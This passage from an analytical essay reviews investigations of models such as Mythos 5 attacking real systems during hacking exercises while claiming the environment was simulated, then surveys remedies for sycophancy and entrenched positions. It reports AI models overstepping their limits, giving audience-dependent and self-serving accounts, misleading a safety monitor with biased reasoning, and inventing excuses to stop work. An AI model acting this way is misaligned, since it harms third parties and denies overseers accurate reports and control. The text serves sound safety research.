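| Model | Attempted the final step in the new exercises | Attacked despite saying it would harm real people | Attacked despite saying the maintainer was real |
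|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Left out of the main comparison | Left out of the main comparison |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Yes | Slightly at most |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Yes | Slightly at most |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | No, it didn't attack | No, it didn't attack |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Yes | Slightly at most |

The last two columns differ only in the question asked, so a reviewer who relies on one question could easily miss or exaggerate the gap. A low rate in the new exercises doesn't necessarily show restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

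Anthropic also replayed the AISI incident. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

Comparisons with newer models are less certain, because those models may realise that they are being tested. This possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the new exercises. It came up much more often with later Anthropic models, so their better results may come from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the main replays of the incident.

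### Answers that shifted as the attack went on

The investigation's appendix contains the result closest to justification escalation. The researchers took the 25 runs in which Mythos 5 had all 16 clarifications and questioned it about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model more often called the maintainer simulated and said that attacking would help it complete the exercise. The number of invalid justifications in its answers also rose.

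New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. The researchers had Opus 5 read the tool calls and their results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, and judge whether they suggested a link between the maintainer and the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in only 1. Mythos 5 also kept giving the same invalid justifications it had given at the start. The replays were in fact simulated, but only 9% of runs showed Mythos 5 considering whether its tool results were.

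The reasons accumulated, and the stated position became firmer without evidence to warrant it, but these two trends aren't independent. All the invalid justifications support "simulated", so a "simulated" answer will naturally contain more of them than a "real" one. If more answers are "simulated", the total will rise even if the number of bad reasons per "simulated" answer stays the same. Showing accumulation separately would require counting the reasons within the "simulated" answers alone.

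These runs began from summaries that usually led Mythos 5 to admit the harm when asked, yet it attacked anyway. Its answers then moved towards a view that would excuse the attack. Given that order, it seems more likely that the reasons followed the attack than that they caused it.

### Anthropic's two accounts of its own incidents

Anthropic had meanwhile found similar behaviour in separate hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that the exercises had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

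Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the set-up. It said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that this belief was arguably reasonable given the prompt. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though it conceded that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what it wanted.

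Some details fit this account poorly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet were real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the date was 2026, which was the correct date. AISI's catalogue of invalid justifications lists the same argument at 12%.

Critics replied that Anthropic had inferred a belief from what the model wrote, although a chain of thought can omit or misstate what drives an action. They suspected that the model had adopted the belief because the belief let it continue the task. They proposed inserting a sentence saying that the target was real, to see whether the attack would stop. Others found the July account somewhat reassuring, since a model that is merely confused should stop once told the truth. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a complaint from Nathan Calvin, one of the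 company's critics, that Anthropic had also given Congress the misconfiguration explanation, in a letter it later walked back.

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the claim about belief. Anthropic said it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from Claude's own statements. It described two problems, which were biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively in ways that justified the model's actions) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm). It judged the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying.

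One of its experiments compared how Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence in and out of context. Fresh copies of the model saw each tool result from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of a simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%.

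Some of this difference could be legitimate. The fresh copies hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and a careful reader of that prompt would also lean towards "simulated". But a careful reader would become less sure as the contrary evidence built up, and Mythos 5 mostly did the opposite. When Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, the share of answers admitting this was:

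- about 88% shortly after it committed to its plan, near action 70
- about 60% until action 170
- about 15% by action 250
- close to zero after the first compaction, near action 870
- about 40% just after the second compaction, near action 1,690, and then about 30%

This decline resembles the shift in AISI's replays. The rebound after the second compaction suggests the model's answers depended on the text in its context rather than on a settled view. But a fall followed the first compaction, so a new summary doesn't reliably undo the drift.

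Challenging the model could also make its stated position firmer. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 1–2% or less, although the question had given it no new evidence about the target. The low rate of stopping also counts against inattention as a full explanation, since the question had drawn the model's attention to the harm.

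The model's answers also varied with the audience. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls this effect small, but it is another reason not to treat any single answer as the model's belief.

### Did the reasons do any work?

Anthropic also ran the kind of test critics had asked for. It edited the transcripts and replayed them from points just before or during the harmful conduct. The results differ sharply between models. The table compares conduct in unedited replays with conduct after each edit.

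| Model | Edit | Conduct without the edit | Conduct with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | About 45% acted outside the test environment | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits as the latest message | 0% stopped | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 0% stopped | 40% stopped |
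| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 5.5% stopped | 100% stopped |
| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the internet was simulated | 5.5% stopped | 0% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target was a real business | About 69% acted against the target | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | About 69% acted against the target | About 23% |

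For the internal research model, which Anthropic hasn't released, the stated reasons appear to have caused its behavior. Adding a neutral sentence to its reasoning led it to stop in 14% of replays, so the statement that the situation was real had a large effect beyond that of adding text. But a model may treat a confident sentence in its own reasoning as a decision already made rather than as evidence. The model also seldom concluded on its own that the situation was real. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model had tested whether the internet was real, it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

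Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, while a notice refusing access stopped most of the attacks. The remaining activity was nearly all read-only. The assumption seems to have guided the model's conduct, so this is the closest of the cases to an honest error, though a careless one. In its reasoning, the model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when the investigators asked who had authorised it to test a real company's system, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

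Signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not change its conduct. AISI found the same gap between stated view and conduct. In both investigations, the claim about a simulation mostly accompanied actions that the model would have taken anyway.

However, Mythos 5 did respond to the facts once they left no room for doubt. In another edit, Anthropic added a line stating outright that the model had reached the public internet. Mythos 5 then never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. AISI's explicit clarifications may have failed partly because of their placement. They were scattered through a long summary that still contained the plan, while Anthropic's line came in the latest tool result. The reminder about the task's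 limits also lost more than half of its effect after three turns of the model's own activity.

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also biased how the model read new evidence. If so, the ongoing work could have produced both the persistence and the excuses. That would explain why AISI found more excuses as the attack continued, even if the excuses had no effect.

Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to explain as a purely honest error. An honestly mistaken model should stop once it accepts that its target may be real, and should give roughly the same answer in public and in private. But deliberate deception isn't established either. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity sometimes suggested unspoken doubts, but those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic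 treats the results as inconclusive.

The reasons may have helped sustain the attack in a way that neither investigation could detect. AISI removed misleading words such as "personas" from every summary it used, and Mythos 5 attacked nearly every time. This left the rate so little room to rise that the replays couldn't show whether the original wording had made an attack more likely. A better test would start from a point where the model attacks in about half of the replays, keep the plan and earlier actions, delete only the claims that the target was simulated, and measure whether the model stopped more often.

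Even if the reasons had no effect on the model, they can affect whoever reads them. For example, biased reasoning can persuade an automated monitor that a harmful action is harmless.

### How far to trust the findings

Järviniemi and colleagues note that they relied heavily on the models' own chains of thought and answers to questions, which they had no clear way to verify. The replays of conduct are stronger evidence because they record what the model did, although an AI judge still had to classify it. Anthropic is most confident in the differences between conditions and less confident in absolute rates, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient would affect every condition in much the same way.

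The replays also took place in simulated environments, where a model that says "this is simulated" is right. In Anthropic's later replications, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, and it treated the situation as fake in some way in all of those harmful runs. It isn't clear in how many of them it was making excuses and in how many it had correctly recognised the test. AISI's study of the original incident is less affected by this problem, because the clarifications described the maintainer as real and Mythos 5 rarely questioned its tool results.

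Both investigations concern hacking exercises, which reward persistence and already instruct the model to attack, so they don't show how often a model would argue this way in other work, such as planning a software release or advising a town. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they call their evidence for this indirect. Anthropic, which could examine the training, found no single root cause.

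METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR for a separate review. Neither independent review seems to have appeared yet. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses a different document and relies only on Anthropic's internal report. The planned reviews should be more informative because investigators who neither built the model nor ran the test would see the transcripts.

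## Reducing escalation without making the model give way

Making a model give way more easily would reduce escalation, but the model would also give way to users who are wrong. A useful remedy makes the model more responsive to good objections but not to bad ones. The simplest remedies take a user about a minute, while the most demanding require a developer to retrain the model.

### Asking again in a fresh conversation

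A user can copy the question and the evidence into a new conversation and leave out the model's answers. In the street example, the user would paste in the takings figures but not the model's recommendation. The model then has no earlier position to defend and no earlier reasons of its own to build on.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) retested three models on questions they had first answered correctly, both with the full history and in a fresh context. In both conditions, the final message told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. With the full history, the most affected model gave 16 correct and 17 false answers to 46 questions. In a fresh context, it gave 41 correct answers and no false ones. The other two models each gained only two correct answers in a fresh context.

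Telling a model to ignore something seems a poor substitute for deleting it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 kinds of decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far these details moved the log-odds of "yes" over "no". For GPT-4.1, the average shift was 3.85 by default, 4.64 when they told it to ignore the details, and 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The instructions reduced some of the systematic favouritism, but they moved the model's answers further from those it gave when it didn't have the details. Typing "forget your earlier answer" into the same conversation is therefore unlikely to help much.

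Starting again can also work better than self-criticism. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small code-writing models that either retried from scratch or reflected on their own failed program. The smallest model's solve rate was 6.1 points lower with reflection than with fresh retries. The largest model did equally well with both, but wrote 2.5 times as much text when reflecting.

A fresh answer isn't necessarily better. It shows what the model tends to say without the earlier conversation, and that may also be wrong. A single fresh answer may also differ from the old one by chance. The user decides what to copy into the new conversation, and an annoyed user may leave out the model's best argument.

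### Removing or relabelling the earlier answer

An operator who controls the conversation history can keep the user's messages and remove only the model's. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) found that replacing Qwen3-8B's earlier replies with neutral placeholders brought its final predictions closer to those it made when given all the evidence at once. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with invented cities, hiding Gemma's earlier answer roughly doubled how often it changed its answer. Shortening the history also saves money, and Huang and colleagues often maintained reply quality with about an eighth of the context.

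Removal fails when later messages depend on the removed text, as when a user writes "expand your second point". It also deletes the model's concessions, so the model may repeat a claim it had already withdrawn.

Relabelling keeps the text but changes who appears to have written it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

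blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when it is the user's)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's but only 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models that didn't reason at length was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced this average by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word, so relabelling may help many current models less.

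Tsui planted these errors, and the models were much worse at catching errors they had made themselves. When Tsui moved those errors into a user message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model may often repeat its mistake because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, in which case moving the mistake into a user message can't help.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models working through problems step by step. They inserted a wrong statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into the model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other conditions, they first repeated the same statement in a user message, a tool's response or a block labelled as memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the statement. Each row covers 30 problems.

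| Model and task | In its own reasoning only | Repeated by the user | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 93% |

At least one new label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, though not for GPT-OSS-20B, which already rejected most of the errors. The starting rates are low partly because Chen and colleagues kept only problems in which the model had left the error uncorrected when it wasn't asked to audit.

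Repeating a claim inside the model's own reasoning, which draws attention to it, raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, without a new speaker, raised Qwen's rejection rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, so part of the gain came from the separation and part from the speaker label. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered Qwen's rate to 3%.

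However, relabelling did not reliably improve the final answers. The models had often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. The main benefit is that the model visibly rejects a particular claim, which a reviewer can record. Someone also has to choose which claim to relabel, which Chen and colleagues could do because they had inserted the error themselves.

The new label can introduce its own bias. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four frontier models followed an unsupported wrong claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one sentence telling Qwen to treat the memory block as true raised its acceptance of false claims from 3.3% to 70%. A user who wants the model to check its claim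 about shop takings could therefore write "An earlier draft claims that takings recover after a year. Is that right?" This wording is accurate and gives the claim no special authority.

### Asking what would change the stance

Before asking for reasons, a user can ask the model what evidence would change its recommendation. In the street example, the model might say it would change its recommendation if takings stayed down for more than two years. When the user then reports three years without recovery, the model has to reconsider or openly abandon its own test. If the user asks only after giving the figures, the model can choose a test that its recommendation already passes.

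No published experiment seems to measure whether this question prevents hardening. In the closest method, from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. It then uses this record and the detail in the reply to decide whether to keep its answer, check it, ask a question or fix a mistake. The method is meant to stop agents giving way too easily, but the record would also show when an agent had ignored its own standard of evidence.

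*Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes prompts that make a model look for cases where its guess might fail. The model has to discover a hidden rule about groups of three numbers by proposing examples. One prompt requires each new example to be the opposite of the last in some respect. Another requires the model to state two rules, one for the groups that fit and one for those that don't. Someone could adapt the second prompt to the street-closure question by asking the model for the conditions under which closing the street would be right and those under which it would be wrong.

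A condition stated in advance can still fail if the model reinterprets the evidence, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that the internet was fake. The condition should therefore name something that another person can check, such as a revenue figure and a date.

### Having a second model check the reasons

A second model can check the reasons without being shown which position they support. The reviewer can remove the conclusion from each reason and ask the second model about the claim alone, as in the separate check of the claim about recovery. Mixing in claims from the other side makes the position harder to infer.

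Anthropic measured how much persuasive text can mislead a judge by running one of its monitors on the transcript of Mythos 5's incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's argument that its environment was simulated, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought. A judge that evaluates reasons has to read them, but checking each one separately prevents a confident overall argument from making every claim seem more credible.

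The judge can also give the first model an answer from outside the conversation. Christian and Mazor report that models became far less sycophantic when they were given the answer of a copy that hadn't been shown the user's opinion. Sometimes, though, the models rejected that answer and agreed with the user.

The second model's answer can also put pressure on the first model. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open-weight models what other models had supposedly answered. One wrong answer from another model reversed 11.2% of correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and four matching wrong answers reversed 22.8%. Giving the first model the judge's evidence, such as a link to the takings figures, is safer than giving it a verdict that it might adopt without checking.

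### What developers can change in training

Developers can train models to correct themselves. Tsui counted words that might signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", in training datasets. The typical example contained none in several common datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

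A model with a small blind spot corrects its own errors about as often as the user's, but it may still fail to correct most errors of either kind. On errors taken from real mathematical solutions, the retrained Llama reached the right answer in 23% of cases when the error was its own and 30% when it was the user's.

Anthropic reports that a different kind of training reduced biased reasoning. In one example, developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, then reward the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. This removes the incentive to argue that a rule doesn't apply.

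To test such training, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with more of these tasks. It then compared the result with the released model in 12 simulated scenarios, using another model to rate biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through training | about 5.2 | 6 |
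| Trained further with more of these tasks | about 2.8 | 2 |
| Released model | about 4.1 | 4 |

This finding comes from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company seems to have replicated it. The scenarios gave models an incentive to cross boundaries while completing a task, so the scores don't show whether the same training makes a model take a user's objections into account.

Anthropic had earlier versions of a few such tasks when it trained Mythos 5. It left them out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. That version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions, so the absence of the tasks may not explain the preference. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and doubts they caused much laziness.

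Rewarding a model for stopping at real obstacles could also make it lazy, so developers should measure how often it gives up on tasks it could finish legitimately. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's training found biased arguments for giving up as well as for pressing on. In 18.6% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning, the model had made up an excuse to stop.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Because both are published, others can judge the models against them, but reading them doesn't show whether a model does what they describe.

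### Why firmness can make a model stop listening

A model that never changes its answer isn't sycophantic, but it can't be corrected when it's wrong. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, when a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected useful corrections.

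Prompts against sycophancy had the same problem. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made models less likely to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources. Across the frontier models, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in accepting these suggestions had a correlation of 0.87. Shapira and colleagues also disabled 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two small open-weight models. The models deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviours partly share a mechanism.

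Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two behaviours separately in four small models:

- **Unsupported yielding** is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user suggests a wrong answer without evidence.
- **Rational updating** is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when it receives a note with supporting evidence.

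They trained the models with pairs of replies, rewarding the better one. One kind of training taught a model to keep correct answers under pressure. Another, which they call joint training, also taught it to correct wrong answers when given evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A good result is a fall in yielding and a rise in updating.

| Questions | Resistance training: yielding / updating | Joint training: yielding / updating |
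|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 / +0.1 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts | −41.9 / +9.6 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 / −53.7 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

Resistance training did the most damage on fact-checking, where it reduced updating much more than yielding. Joint training avoided this trade-off on three of the four sets of questions, improving both behaviours. It worked less well for other models. For Qwen3-8B, which yielded least at the start, it improved both behaviours on only one set.

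The notes in this test always supported the correct answer. A model that changed its answer to match any document would therefore get a perfect score for updating, even though a false document would easily lead it to a wrong answer.

Hussain and Nielbo presented right and wrong suggestions in the same form. They define *resistance* as the share of correct answers that a model keeps when four other models unanimously give the same wrong answer, and *receptivity* as the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the others are right. They compared six methods for reducing conformity. Five required the model to answer immediately, and these mostly increased resistance by reducing receptivity. On a plot of the average results, these five methods and the untreated models fell close to a single downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier.

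The table shows changes in percentage points for three of the methods.

| Method and questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, general knowledge | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| "Change only for a reason you can name", general knowledge | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason before answering, general knowledge | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| The same, subjects where the model can work out the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
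| The same, subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Reason before answering, difficult science | +4.7 | −10.0 |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the instruction about a nameable reason to avoid the trade-off, but it didn't work. That makes sense, because the other models gave no evidence. A model that can't check an answer can't tell whether the group is right, so an instruction can only make it trust the group more or less. Reasoning first helped where the model could produce its own evidence.

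A model can rarely derive the answer to a policy question, but it can often look up relevant facts. Hussain and Nielbo expect that giving models a search or calculation tool would improve both resistance and receptivity, though they haven't tested this. In the street example, "find takings figures from similar towns before you answer" is therefore a more promising instruction than "be open-minded" or "stand your ground".

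### Testing a remedy with good and bad objections

Tests of a remedy should measure responses to good and bad objections separately. The two kinds should look alike, so that a model can't pass by accepting every objection that contains numbers. In the street example, a good objection could report three years of takings from a similar town that closed its main street. A bad one could give equally detailed figures from a town that kept its street open to cars and claim they show that closure does harm.

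Two people who haven't seen the model's replies should decide in advance which objections are good and what response each one warrants. A strong objection may justify a Saturday trial or lower confidence, but not a complete reversal.

*SWAY* (2026) applied a similar check to questions such as whether the United States should continue fracking. It prompted the model to reason through a counterfactual before answering, to reduce the influence of a user's assumptions. Across 100 questions, the model still agreed more when given supporting evidence and less when given opposing evidence. This is encouraging, but it is easier to tell which side evidence supports than whether it is sound.

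In this invented example, an experimenter tests an instruction to "hold your position unless the user gives a compelling reason". Each cell has 200 replays spread over many policy questions. The good objections, and only those, warrant a change of answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, no answers change in the matched controls, which have no objection.

| | Changes after bad objections | Changes after good objections |
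|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 70 of 200 (35%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| With the instruction | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The instruction cut unjustified changes by more than two thirds, but it also cut justified changes by more than half. An experiment that used only bad objections would miss the second effect. Per 100 objections of each kind, the model makes 25 fewer mistakes by accepting bad objections but 35 more by rejecting good ones, so its total rises from 70 mistakes to 80.

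Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on what share of users' objections are bad. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, it reduces the total only when that share is more than 58%, because 35 / (25 + 35) is about 0.58. With 80 bad objections and 20 good ones, mistakes would fall from 35 to 22.

The same figures can show whether the model became better at telling good objections from bad ones. A standard method from signal detection theory converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, then subtracts the position for bad objections from the position for good ones. Without the instruction, 65% and 35% become 0.39 and −0.39, a difference of 0.77 (calculated before rounding). With it, 30% and 10% become −0.52 and −1.28, a difference of 0.76. The instruction made the model less likely to change its answer without making it better at recognising when it should.
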